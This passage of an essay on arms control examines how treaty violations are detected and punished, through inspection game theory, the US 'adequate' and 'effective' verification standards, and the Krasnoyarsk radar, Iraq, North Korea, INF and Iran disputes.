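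O'Neill also shows that a better system can leave a government less certain that an alarm is real. If the other side knows that the system has improved, it is less likely to cheat, so an alarm is more likely to be false. If the earlier system with a 1 percent false alarm rate were good enough to cut the chance of a violation from 5 percent a year to 1 percent, the chance that an alarm is real would drop from 83 percent to 48 percent. The government would be better off, since it would face far fewer violations, but it might be reluctant to act on alarms. A rival that noticed this reluctance would have a reason to start cheating again.

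### Punishment in inspection games

Game theorists have studied this circularity since Iklé's time. An inspection game is a mathematical model in which an inspector with limited resources tries to make another party, the inspectee, follow a set of rules. According to the survey *Inspection Games in Arms Control*, the first phase of this work ran from about 1961 to 1968 and concentrated on the nuclear test ban. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned some of the early studies. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) treats inspection as an extension of statistical testing in which the party under test may try to fool the tester.

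The models usually assume that punishment follows detection. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus 2004) starts with ticket checks on public transport in Munich, where a passenger who dodges the fare pays a fine if an inspector comes. If the fine is twenty times the fare, checking one passenger in twenty makes dodging no cheaper than paying. Avenhaus then models arms control in a similar way, with a fixed loss for a state whose violation the inspector detects. His condition for compliance is the formula above with r set to one. At a detection probability of 0.9, a penalty of just over a ninth of the gain would be enough. With r at 0.1, the same formula requires a penalty about ninety times as large. A state that breaks an arms treaty has more reason to hope it will escape punishment than a Munich passenger, who can be fairly sure that the transport company will collect the fine.

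Much of the theory concerns how to use a limited number of inspections. The RAND mathematician Melvin Dresher devised a game in which the inspector must spread a few visits over a larger number of periods, while the inspectee counts the visits and chooses when to cheat. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) generalises this game. If the inspector has one visit for two periods and the inspectee can predict when it will come, the inspectee can safely cheat in the other period. The inspector therefore has to choose at random. The test-ban negotiators were arguing about much the same problem when they discussed an annual quota of inspections.

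Wittman finds that better verification technology gets used less often. To see why this might happen, suppose cheating on a treaty becomes unprofitable once the chance of detection reaches 20 percent. Inspections that find half of all violations have to take place 40 percent of the time, while those that find 80 percent need to take place only 25 percent of the time. So a government that buys better instruments may inspect less often and deter cheating about as well as before.

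Several of these theorists, including Steven Brams and D. Mark Kilgour, whose work Wittman cites, have asked whether an inspector does better by announcing its plans first. Avenhaus shows why it might. If the inspectee were certain to comply, verification would produce only costly false alarms, so the inspector would prefer not to verify. But without verification, the inspectee would cheat, so there is no stable outcome in which it always complies. The inspector can solve this problem by announcing beforehand how much evidence will trigger an alarm and credibly committing to that rule. The inspectee then does best by complying.

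This result, which the literature calls inspector leadership, solves only part of Iklé's problem. The inspector commits itself to inspecting and raising alarms, and in the model punishment follows automatically. An international agency could plausibly make that commitment, but it could not promise that its member governments would impose sanctions or rearm, and a violator would be more likely to doubt that promise.

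The inspector may also misjudge how large a penalty it needs, because G and L depend on what the other government wants. *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991) examines a game in which the inspector does not know its partner's payoffs. Earlier work had suggested maximising "excess deterrence", which presumably means leaving a margin for error. A margin helps if the violator wants the weapon somewhat more than expected, but not if r is zero.

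Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) comes closer to Iklé's question, because the punishment in its model is one the injured state would choose to carry out. Two states first bargain over the terms of an agreement and then decide continually whether to keep it. If one cheats, the other cannot detect or respond to the violation until some time D has passed. After that, both abandon the agreement for good. Once each expects the other to stop cooperating, neither gains by cooperating alone, so the threat to abandon the agreement is credible.

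Suppose a state receives z a year from the agreement, a from cheating while the other side complies, and −c once both have abandoned it. If it discounts future benefits at a rate i, it will keep the agreement as long as

iD ≤ ln[(a + c)/(a − z)].

For example, let z be 0.5, a be 2 and c be 1, with a discount rate of 10 percent a year. The agreement can survive a delay of up to 6.9 years. If the state loses only the benefits of cooperation when it breaks down, so that c is zero, the limit falls to 2.9 years. Fearon combines detection and response in a single delay, so a year that governments spend arguing over evidence weakens deterrence as much as a year in which nobody notices the violation.

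Fearon assumes permanent abandonment for convenience and writes that his main results do not depend on it. The assumption is still demanding, because both states lose from the breakdown and may prefer to negotiate a new agreement after a few years. A violator that expects this will fear the breakdown less.

In Fearon's model, an agreement is easier to enforce when states care more about the future, but it is also harder to reach. A state that expects to live with the terms for decades has more reason to hold out for better ones. And if both states expect that no version of the agreement would be enforceable, they have no reason to bargain seriously. A government might even accept the other side's terms at once because it does not intend to keep them. Fearon therefore expects serious negotiations mostly where governments already think they can solve the problems of monitoring and enforcement.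 If he is right, existing treaties are an unusually favourable sample, and their record probably makes enforcement look easier than it would be for agreements that nobody has yet tried to negotiate.

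## Later restatements and the demand for detection in time to respond

Fearon's model sets an upper limit on the delay between a violation and the response to it. American officials had been using a rougher version of that limit since the 1970s, when they had to persuade the Senate that treaties with the Soviet Union were verifiable. They asked whether a country would detect a violation soon enough to react, a similar but easier question than Iklé's, which was whether the country could react effectively.

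### "Adequate" and "effective" verification

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced two agreements in 1972, one on missile defences and a five-year interim one on launchers for long-range missiles. In February 1978, while negotiating a second round, SALT II, the Carter administration sent the Senate Foreign Relations Committee a report on Soviet compliance. *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), a critical paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, quotes the administration's main assurance. The administration conceded that it might miss some cheating under SALT II, but said any violation large enough to alter the nuclear balance "would be discovered in time to make an appropriate response." That response could mean expanding American arms programmes and possibly abandoning the treaty.

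Officials called verification of this kind "adequate". The definition excludes violations too small to matter militarily and sets a deadline for detecting the rest. Suppose a hidden missile force would take five years to change the military balance, and the other side would need three years to build a response. The other side would then have two years from the first illegal missile to detect the violation and decide to respond.

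Detection may take up only a small part of that time. Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, counts the political judgment that a violation has occurred and the choice of a response as the last two parts of verification. Under SALT I these could be slow. In 1973 American surveillance found the Soviet Union building about 150 silos of a new design, with doors and suspension equipment like those of working missile launchers. Soviet officials said they were launch control centres. The two governments were still discussing the silos in 1976, and Washington did not accept the Soviet explanation and close the matter until early 1977. If the silos had held missiles, more than three years would have passed between detection and judgment.

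American intelligence could also find something important that the treaty did not forbid. In 1975 the Soviet Union began replacing a 69-cubic-metre missile with the SS-19, which had a volume of about 100 cubic metres. The American delegation had announced in 1972 that it would count any missile of that size as "heavy", a category under strict limits. But the Soviet delegation had never accepted the definition, and the State Department concluded that the SS-19 was not a violation. With no breach to respond to, the United States could only press for a clearer definition in SALT II, which it got.

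The Reagan administration thought "adequate" verification was too lax and demanded "effective" verification. Dewey (1987), in *The Verification Issue*, took "effective" to mean more on-site inspection. He complained that officials in the 1970s had assumed that the mere possibility of detection deterred violations, and he referred readers to Iklé's article for how to respond to them.

The best-known definition of "effective" verification, however, required detection in time to respond. Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, explained this standard in 1988, when the Senate was considering the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. If the other side exceeded the treaty's limits in any militarily significant way, the United States had to be able to detect this early enough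 to respond effectively and deny it the benefit of the violation. Woolf likewise writes that Washington called a treaty effectively verifiable if it was confident of finding serious cheating in time to counter the danger.

A complete ban made this deadline easier to meet because finding a single missile was enough to show a violation. Under a limit of 200, inspectors who found one would have to work out whether the country had more than that.

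A later article in The Foreign Service Journal (2009) made remedies one of three questions for deciding whether a treaty is effectively verifiable. The first is how a state's ability to detect cheating compares with the other side's ability to hide it. The second is how much checking is needed given the other side's record and the consequences of a violation, so a treaty with Britain would need far less than one with North Korea. The third is whether "sufficient remedies" exist that a government could use quickly enough to reverse the damage, and a treaty without them fails the test even if the satellites monitoring it are very good.

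| Standard | Violations it covers | What the response has to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| "Adequate" (SALT II, 1978) | Those large enough to alter the nuclear balance | No stated result, only that it be "appropriate" |
| "Effective" (Nitze, 1988) | Any that are militarily significant | Deny the violator the benefit |
| "Effectively verifiable" (The Foreign Service Journal) | Prohibited activities, weighed by their consequences | Reverse the damage |

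Nitze's version was an improvement because it named the result a response had to produce. But that result is only what Iklé called restoration, so a state that signs in order to cheat could willingly accept an effectively verified treaty. These standards usefully protect the injured party from a military surprise, but they don't require anyone to make the violator worse off.

They also assume that a government with enough time to respond will do so. Officials in 1988 could estimate how long deploying new missiles would take, but they could not know whether a future Congress would pay for them.

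### How much is enough?

In 1985 the physicist Allan Krass examined these standards in *Verification: How Much Is Enough?*, a book for SIPRI. He thought the only workable standard was that a state should be able to detect militarily significant violations in time to respond appropriately, which was close to the standard of Carter's officials. He argued that the quarrel between "adequate" and "effective" was really about military doctrine. Those content with adequate verification believed small changes made no difference when both sides had thousands of warheads. Reagan's officials thought even a marginal lead, or the appearance of one, was worth having, so they worried about smaller violations. Better satellites could not settle that disagreement. Krass pointed out that three administrations had given SALT excellent compliance reports and that Reagan's had rejected it on the same evidence.

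Krass thought the deadline was fairly easy to meet because violations that matter are hard to hide. SIPRI's *Technology and politics*, a chapter of the book, examines a scenario in which the Soviet Union hides 500 missiles, each 25 to 30 metres long, in ordinary-looking sheds and then launches a surprise attack on American missile silos. Soviet leaders would have to assemble the missiles, warheads and crews across the country without anyone noticing, and then bet that the surviving American forces would not retaliate. Krass could not imagine responsible leaders taking such risks.

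This argument depends on large arsenals. If each side had only 50 missiles, 20 hidden ones would matter a lot, and they would be much easier to hide than 500. Krass denied that deep cuts would necessarily require more verification, because he expected states to make such cuts only after they became less suspicious of each other. He may be right, but his reasoning leaves out the state Iklé worried about, which signs a treaty in order to cheat.

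Krass was less optimistic about minor breaches. He thought verification did little to deter a state from stretching a limit or exploiting vague wording, partly because the state might want its rival to notice. He treated Soviet encryption of radio data from missile tests as a form of political communication and thought the best answer was negotiation. The critics he quotes thought instead that Soviet leaders knew "what they have gotten away with under SALT I" and would behave the same way under SALT II.

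He therefore wanted experts from both sides to discuss any ambiguity before either government alleged a violation. This adds a stage between detection and response in which the injured party may get what it wants without punishing anyone. In 1976 the Soviet Union fell behind in dismantling 41 old launchers that it was replacing with missiles on submarines. In the Standing Consultative Commission, the joint body for such disputes, its representatives admitted the delay and accepted an American demand that no more missile submarines begin sea trials until the work was finished. But Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, called the same commission "a diplomatic carpet under which Soviet violations have been continuously swept". A violator acting in bad faith can use consultation to use up the time available for a response.

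### Forty years after Iklé's article

When Roberts revisited Iklé's article in 2001, he found nine changes that affected compliance. Some had made it easier to respond to violations. Iklé had not foreseen that treaties would create permanent bodies to deal with complaints, such as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which can investigate alleged violations. Governments had learned to aim sanctions at particular companies. The worst violators were also no longer superpowers, so Roberts could include pre-emptive strikes among the possible responses.

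Other changes had made a response harder. Permitted defensive work on biological weapons is hard to distinguish from forbidden offensive work, whereas a nuclear test is a distinct event. Some banned activities might also take place in private companies. Campaign groups, news organisations and businesses had joined the argument over each alleged violation. Above all, most treaties now had many members, and a violation that endangered two of them might hardly matter to the rest. Nitze's standard worked best when the country that detected a violation was also the one in danger and could respond alone.

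Roberts thought that multilateral enforcement depended on a few interested states, especially the United States, which took an interest only some of the time and then preferred to act alone. On this point he cites "Compliance Politics" (2000), a critical analysis of treaty enforcement by Harald Müller, who headed the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt and served on German delegations to Non-Proliferation Treaty conferences. *WMD Compliance and Enforcement in a Changing Global Context* (Wunderlich, Müller and Jakob, 2021) considers whether the system needs to adapt. Iklé had mostly asked whether anyone would respond. When a treaty has many parties, it also matters who responds and whether the others accept their right to do so. Roberts expected unilateral American action to reassure allies in the short run but make it harder to build a coalition against the next violator.

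The alternative was the United Nations Security Council, whose role Roberts says Iklé hardly anticipated. When the bodies that run the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties cannot resolve a case, it goes to the Council, which can authorise force. In 1992 its five permanent members declared that they would treat the spread of such weapons as a threat to peace. Roberts thought they had a selfish reason to mean it, because their special status rests on the idea that they can keep the peace. If Iraq or North Korea openly deployed forbidden weapons, the five would look irrelevant.

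Their record up to 2001 was disappointing. They had fallen out over Iraq, and China had ruled out sanctions on North Korea. After India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, the five agreed on the restraint they wanted, but the United States found little or no support for economic penalties. (Neither country had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the tests broke no treaty.) Roberts attributed the failures to how each power saw its place in the world. Russia wanted to distance itself from Washington, for example, and China objected on principle to interfering in other countries' affairs.

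The self-interest he was counting on is probably too weak. All five permanent members share the benefit of a respected Security Council, so each can hope that the others will do what is needed to maintain that respect, while an oil contract with Iraq benefits only the member that signs it. Since each of the five has a veto, a violator needs to win over only one of them. This is a large weakness of the kind Iklé had warned that violators would exploit in international organisations.

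Roberts concluded that the context had changed fundamentally since 1961 but that the problem "has changed hardly at all." Some states still signed agreements intending to cheat. He found few examples of anyone bringing a violator back into compliance without a change of regime such as Russia's. Koch and colleagues later examined this record more systematically, asking the same twelve questions about each of four disputes.

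### Two conclusions from the same failure

Sceptics of arms control cite this history as a reason to avoid treaties with adversaries. Dodge (2026) makes their case in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, the American research institute that also published the study by Koch and colleagues. She quotes Iklé and tries to explain why democracies respond so badly. A government that negotiates a treaty stakes its reputation on it. To accuse the other side of cheating, it has to tell voters that its policy has failed, that they are less safe than it promised and that it needs more money for defence. So it delays, and the violator learns to expect delay.

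Dodge's best example comes from Britain in the 1930s. Thomas Phillips, a senior planner at the Admiralty, had helped to negotiate a naval treaty with Germany. When people questioned whether the new battleship *Bismarck* displaced only 35,000 tons, he replied that the main safeguard was "the good faith of the signatories." The ship displaced 41,700 tons. According to Dodge, the British did not fully accept their mistake until seventeen months after they had sunk the ship.

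Dodge finds the same weakness in New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces from 2011 until it expired in February 2026. Before the Senate approved it, the State Department argued that Russia would hesitate to cheat because the United States could quickly load many more warheads onto its missiles and bombers. Effective verification requires this kind of ready response. Russia later refused inspections, and in February 2023 it suspended the treaty. The United States announced countermeasures that June but did not load the extra warheads.

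The case is less clear than Dodge suggests. Two of the treaty's American negotiators, Rose Gottemoeller and Marshall Brown, wrote in 2023 that the suspension did not jeopardise their country's supreme interests. If Russia kept its forces within the limits, it had gained no military benefit that the United States could deny it. Dodge rightly replies that evidence of larger forces would be hard to find once the inspections had stopped. A violator that blocks verification can prevent others from establishing that it has done anything serious enough to justify a strong response.

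She concludes that the United States would probably be safer without the usual kind of arms control treaty and should not hurry to negotiate another. Her evidence shows that governments often fail to enforce treaties, but it doesn't show that they would be better off without them. Without a treaty, a rival can build the same weapons openly, and inspectors have no right to visit its bases. Even Senator Jon Kyl, a prominent critic of New START, warned in 2009 that the United States would "lose a significant source of information" about Russian forces when the treaty's predecessor expired. Less information means later warning, so a country without a treaty may have less time to respond to a build-up than one whose treaty partner cheats.

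Supporters of arms control can accept most of Dodge's history. Since at least 1990, when Charles Floweree made the case in an article, they have demanded that governments work as hard at looking after treaties as at negotiating them. Edward Ifft, writing in 2014 for a project that promotes nuclear reductions, called the response to violations "probably the weakest aspect of verification regimes" and wanted governments to deal with disputes quickly and effectively. The Foreign Service Journal treated bringing violators back into compliance as part of the verification regime itself.

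The supporters' strongest point is that a treaty can make a response possible. It defines what counts as a breach and gives other governments a reason to join the response even if they are not in danger themselves. Roberts thought the existing treaties had been essential in creating the will to impose harsh terms on Iraq in 1991. With the treaties in place, the United States could point out that Iraq's weapons were forbidden instead of having to persuade its partners that they were intolerable.

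*Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026), published by the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), gives a recent version of the supporters' concern. It holds that a successful verification system needs political and diplomatic as well as technical expertise, and warns that future negotiators may not acquire those skills while talks are stalled. A government can't train experienced diplomats in the week after it discovers a violation, but skilled diplomats are no substitute for a government prepared to act on what they tell it. Roberts noticed that groups in favour of arms control had often shown little interest in violations because they felt they had to defend the treaties from critics.

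The two sides are closer on what to do than on whether to sign. Dodge wants Congress to require an analysis of the likeliest violations before it approves a treaty, with concrete consequences for each. Supporters who want better enforcement would have little reason to object. She admits that such a document could not bind a later Congress or president, but it would give them a plan to debate. She also wants the United States to be able to carry out a full nuclear test within two years and to produce more plutonium cores for warheads. These preparations would let the country respond faster, but a treaty partner might see them as preparations to leave the treaty.

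Sceptics and supporters disagree about whether democratic governments can learn to respond to violations. Sceptics think governments' reluctance comes from elections and from politicians' attachment to their own treaties, so it will return whatever governments plan. Supporters think governments have neglected the problem and could do better. Dodge herself reports that when senators consider a treaty, they almost never discuss in any depth what the United States would do about a violation. If so, the supporters' remedy has hardly been tried, and most of the failures she describes involved treaties that nobody had planned to enforce. Advocates of "deterrence by detection" hope that exposure can partly deter violations without punishment, and Daley's 2026 study applies the demand for a timely response to AI.

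## What followed detection in five arms control disputes

The Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk is one of the easiest treaty violations to follow from both sides, because internal papers from Washington and Moscow are now public. American officials found the radar in 1983 and soon agreed that it broke a treaty. Five years later they still had no response ready, yet in 1989 the Soviet Union agreed to tear the radar down. Disputes with Iraq, North Korea, Russia and Iran ended worse.

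### A radar in the wrong place

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty barred both superpowers from defending their whole territory against missiles. A country could build interceptor missiles in secret and deploy them quickly, but the large radars needed to guide them took five to seven years to build and were impossible to hide from satellites. A new radar would therefore be an early sign that the other side was preparing a forbidden defence. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars, which watch for incoming missiles, only on the edge of a country's territory and facing outward.

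In July 1983 American intelligence spotted a large radar under construction in central Siberia. According to Koch and colleagues, it stood more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east, across Soviet territory. One of its two buildings eventually reached 270 feet. Analysts estimated that work had begun in 1981 or 1982, so American satellites had missed it for a year or more, perhaps because nobody had much reason to search that region.

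The Soviet Union seems to have chosen an illegal site for its radar mostly to save money. In Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), Michael Krepon draws on the account of two Soviet insiders, Aleksandr Savelyev and Nikolay Detinov. Soviet radar coverage had a gap to the north-east. Building at a legal site near Norilsk would have meant working in brutal weather with no roads or railways, so the defence minister and the General Staff chose Krasnoyarsk and prepared a cover story that the radar would track satellites. Former Soviet officials also say the government knew the site was illegal and expected the Americans to find it quickly, but thought they would treat the violation as a technicality. If so, better American satellites would not have deterred the Soviet government.

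Some Pentagon officials suspected that the radar was meant to direct interceptors in a nationwide missile defence, for which they thought the site was ideal. The CIA concluded in 1986 that the radar's main job was early warning, and Hoffman (2010), in *The Glasnost tours*, says the agency was right about both the purpose and the reason for the location. But the CIA's report stayed secret until 2000. The disagreement affected how strong a response seemed justified, since a badly placed early-warning radar was a much smaller threat than the centre of a national missile defence.

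In January 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the radar was "almost certainly" a violation of the treaty, and a year later it dropped the qualification. The Soviet claim that the radar tracked satellites was weak because it faced the horizon, while a satellite tracker would face the sky. Soviet officials privately knew that the radar was a violation. Vitaly Katayev (1986), a staff member of the Communist Party's Central Committee, wrote in an internal note that building it "indeed contradicts" the treaty because its antenna faced inward.

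In November 1987 six senior Soviet officials, including the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, signed *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, a memorandum that the National Security Archive later published. They made little effort to defend the radar and discussed what the Soviet Union might get for giving it up. Koch and colleagues report most of the offers below, Hoffman reports the October 1987 offer, and the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* reports the July 1988 offer.

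| Date | Soviet offer | What Moscow wanted in return |
|---|---|---|
| October 1985 | Stop building the radar | A halt to work on American radars in Greenland and Britain |
| October 1987 | Stop building for a year | Nothing |
| July 1988 | Dismantle the radar | American promise to keep the ABM Treaty for nine or ten more years |
| September 1988 | Turn the site into an international space centre | American acceptance of the converted site |
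| September 1989 | Dismantle the radar | Nothing |

The United States refused every offer but the last. It said its radars in Greenland and Britain were legal upgrades to stations that predated the treaty. It also distrusted a halt in construction. Reagan (1987), in *Letter to the Speaker of the House of Representatives*, pointed out that the remaining work was indoors, where satellites could not detect whether it had stopped.

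### Whether to declare a material breach

For several years the United States responded mainly with complaints. American delegates raised the radar at eight successive sessions of the Standing Consultative Commission, without result. In May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would stop observing the limits of SALT II, which it had never ratified. He was responding to Soviet violations in general, and he softened the decision by promising not to deploy more missiles or warheads than the Soviet Union.

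In March 1987 Reagan told Congress that compliance with past agreements was "an essential prerequisite" for new ones. Nine months later he signed the INF Treaty with the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk still standing. Soviet leaders then had some reason to discount the next warning of this kind.

The ABM Treaty required a review every five years, and the next was due by October 1988. Twenty senators urged Reagan to use it to declare the radar a material breach, which the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines as the violation of a provision essential to a treaty's purpose. A material breach entitles the other party to suspend or end the treaty. Colin Powell, the national security adviser, sent Reagan a staff paper on whether to declare one with his *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Powell)*. The United States could already respond in any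 way the treaty allowed, so it needed the declaration only if it wanted to go further. No government agency was proposing to suspend any part of the treaty.

Opponents of declaring a material breach warned that doing so without taking action "may signal political weakness". The longer the United States then waited, the harder it would be politically to use the right it had claimed. Supporters thought that keeping quiet would look weak. They asked what later administrations would do about less obvious cases if this one could not call such a clear violation a material breach.

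Reagan's advisers debated the question in front of him on 6 July 1988, according to *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting* in the State Department's series *Foreign Relations of the United States*. Frank Carlucci, the defence secretary, wanted the declaration and said that "verification is worthless without compliance". Edwin Meese, the attorney general, compared the Soviet Union to a burglar who climbs in through a window and out again. He argued that the crime was complete once the burglar was inside, and that halting construction likewise did not undo the violation.

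Max Kampelman, speaking for the State Department side, called "material breach" magic words that everyone would take as preparation for leaving the treaty. General Robert Herres, representing the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought there could be no material breach until the radar was switched on. The Chiefs also worried that the Soviet Union could build a missile defence faster than the United States if the treaty collapsed. Nitze, who had told the Senate that verification should allow a timely response, thought the practical effect of a declaration would be "zero". He expected the Soviet Union to use the Vienna Convention's procedures to tie the United States up for years.

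Both camps were probably right that the United States risked looking weak. A declaration would have shown that it had no response to follow, and silence after years of protest would have suggested the same. Carlucci admitted at the meeting that the government should have had a proportionate response ready to announce. The CIA director, William Webster, expected the Soviet Union to react to a declaration by waiting for the next president to take office.

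Domestic politics also complicated the choice. According to an *Editorial Note* in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, some advisers feared a fight at the Republican convention unless Reagan made the charge more serious. Vice President Bush's staff wanted to hold the review in July to keep it out of the election campaign. The White House's congressional liaison told Reagan that most members of the House, which had unanimously called the radar a violation, would not know what "material breach" meant.

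In a second memorandum, Powell warned Reagan that he would have no proportionate response ready even if he made the declaration. Reagan decided not to make it before or during the review and ordered the Pentagon to develop options. The review ended on 31 August without agreement. The United States then said that new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" while the radar stood, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*.

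### The Pentagon's eleven options

Late in 1988, *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Carlucci to the President's Assistant* listed eight military programmes and three policy changes as the Pentagon's possible responses to the violation. They included keeping old missile submarines in service, deploying 50 more long-range missiles and speeding up parts of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's research programme on missile defence. Officials judged the options against thirteen criteria, including cost, speed, proportion to the violation and likely influence on Moscow, and none met them all.

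Carlucci wrote in the covering memorandum that the options had limited military use and that Congress was unlikely to pay for them. Officials had already discarded a plan to postpone the retirement of two submarines by a year, because both would run out of fuel during 1989. Several options would have exceeded the treaty's limits, but most of these would have taken at least two years to do so. The only option available immediately was to refuse to attend a meeting of the Standing Consultative Commission.

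If the Soviet Union was preparing a national missile defence, none of the options would have countered it. Carlucci estimated that countering it would take a commitment about ten times as large. On a normal schedule the Soviet Union would have finished the radar between 1986 and 1989, so the United States could easily have still been studying its options when the radar started working. It had detected the violation in time but then used up the warning time.

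Carlucci thought Reagan had already chosen the best response, which was to sign no new strategic arms treaty until the Soviet Union had dealt with the radar. Reagan never declared a material breach. Two days before he left office, he wrote in his diary, "We do not have time to change that" (quoted in another *Editorial Note* in the State Department's series).

### Why the Soviet Union gave it up

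In September 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev promised in a letter to the new American president, George H. W. Bush, to tear the radar down without conditions. A month later Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that a station "equal in size to the Egyptian Pyramids" had openly violated the treaty, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reported. He said the leadership had needed four years to sort the matter out. Hoffman doubts this because Shevardnadze had signed the 1987 memorandum.

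Koch and colleagues make a good case that American persistence deserves most of the credit, with Gorbachev's rise to power second. The United States turned down every proposal that would have left the buildings standing, including one to remove only the equipment. It could also withhold the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the two governments were negotiating and Gorbachev wanted. Krepon likewise thinks Gorbachev accepted demolition because he needed such a treaty.

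The American demand hardly changed between 1984 and 1989, so persistence alone cannot explain why the Soviet answer changed. A change of leader cannot explain it either, because Gorbachev came to power in March 1985 and kept the radar for more than four years. His priorities seem to have shifted during that time. He came to believe that he could not restructure the economy without cutting military spending and gaining more control over the armed forces. In September 1987 the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov won permission to show the site to a group of American congressmen, who took more than a thousand photographs.

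By September 1989 the Soviet concession on the radar was one of several. At the same meeting with the Americans, according to a record in the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library (1989), the Soviet side also stopped insisting that START wait for an agreement on missile defence and space weapons. Gorbachev's government wanted a treaty and was removing obstacles to it, including the radar, which was an obstacle only because the United States had made it one.

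More military pressure might not have worked faster. William Graham, Reagan's science adviser, argued in July 1988 that giving SDI full funding and freedom from the treaty would scare the Soviet Union into taking down the radar. But Podvig, in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, uses Soviet archives to show that SDI made arms control negotiations harder. In July 1985 Soviet leaders approved large missile defence and space weapons programmes of their own. Support for these programmes faded once arms control talks made progress and Soviet engineers found cheaper ways to defeat an American defence. Podvig writes about SDI, not the radar, but his evidence counts against Graham's advice.

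The dispute probably ended in 1989 because of political change in Moscow. Gorbachev would have preferred to keep the building idle or turn it into a space centre, but he agreed to demolish it because the Americans persisted. Withholding START would have mattered much less to his predecessors, who cared less about good relations with Washington.

The Soviet Union lost little beyond the wasted construction and some embarrassment, so the outcome was closer to restoration than to punishment. Demolition began only around May 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990). Bush softened his condition and signed START in July 1991, before the demolition was finished. In 1992 the United States agreed in principle that Russia could turn what was left into a furniture factory.

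### Iraq, 1991–2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Inspectors repeatedly caught Iraq making false declarations and blocking access to sites, and in 1995 a defector exposed the full extent of its secret nuclear programme. The Council kept economic sanctions in place throughout. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days, and in March 2003 they led an invasion.

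Iraq had destroyed most of its undeclared weapons soon after the 1991 war, but no inspectors were present to confirm it. It then refused to explain what had happened to them, which strengthened the belief in Washington, London and elsewhere that it still had large stocks. Koch and colleagues judge that the 1998 bombing did more harm than good. Inspectors did not return for almost four years, so the American and British governments knew less than they might have about Iraq's weapons when they decided to invade.

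The invasion settled the question at what Koch and colleagues call an enormous price. By 2003 the remaining violation was mainly Iraq's failure to account for weapons it no longer had. The American and British governments had the political will to act, but they drew the wrong conclusion from the evidence. The earlier measures may have worked better than they seemed to. American investigators reported in 2004 that Saddam Hussein had planned to rebuild his weapons programmes once sanctions ended, which suggests that the sanctions were restraining him.

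### North Korea, 1992–2006

In 1992 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the United Nations system, found signs that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it had declared. The United States considered sanctions and an air strike but negotiated instead. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors.

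In 2002, the United States learned that North Korea was committing another violation by secretly working on uranium enrichment, a different way to make material for a bomb. Washington and its partners stopped the fuel shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and restarted its plutonium programme. At six-country talks in September 2005, North Korea again promised to disarm, but it tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006.

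Koch and colleagues describe much of this period as a cycle of North Korean provocations and American concessions. That is fair for the years after 2003, but the 1994 agreement did stop plutonium production at the country's main site for eight years. The American response to the second violation, uranium enrichment, ended that freeze. Enrichment was probably the slower route to a bomb, and cutting off fuel deliveries over it gave North Korea an excuse to return to plutonium, which it used in its 2006 test. The United States had correctly detected cheating and responded to it, but it had no good way to punish North Korea without losing the part of the agreement that was working.

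### Russia and the INF Treaty, 2014–2019

In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a range the INF Treaty prohibited. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001 because the negotiators had thought ten years of inspections would be enough after the old missiles were gone. Russia at first would not admit that the missile existed, and later said its range was within the limit.

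The Obama administration demanded that Russia destroy the missiles. In 2015 it considered economic penalties and military measures, but according to Koch and colleagues it took no public action. The Trump administration announced a new sea-launched nuclear missile in 2018, partly in response. In February 2019 it gave notice that the United States would leave the treaty, which ended that August.

Russia kept its missiles. The United States regained the right to build similar ones, but it would need years to deploy them and allies willing to host them. In the Arms Control Wonk article, Krepon suggests that Russian generals had always resented the treaty and wanted back what Gorbachev had given up. He calls this speculative. If he is right, ending the treaty was hardly a penalty for Russia, and the American withdrawal also let Russia share the blame. Vladimir Putin may have been glad to lose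 the treaty, unlike Gorbachev, who had given up the Krasnoyarsk radar because he wanted a treaty.

### Iran, 2002–2026

In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building a secret uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, and IAEA inspectors confirmed this the following year. The Security Council imposed sanctions from 2006. Under a 2015 agreement with six world powers, Iran gave up about 98 percent of its enriched uranium in return for sanctions relief. The agreement contained an unusual response to violations, called snapback. If a participant complained that Iran was seriously breaking its promises, the old UN sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could not protect Iran with a veto, because a veto would block only the vote to keep the sanctions lifted.

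The United States withdrew from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in May 2018, although inspectors had been reporting that Iran was keeping within the deal's limits. It restored its own sanctions, and from 2019 Iran exceeded the limits one after another. By 2021 Iran was enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to the level for weapons. Detection was easy because Iran announced most of the steps itself. Governments disagreed about the remedy, partly because the United States, which demanded the strongest one, had already left the agreement.

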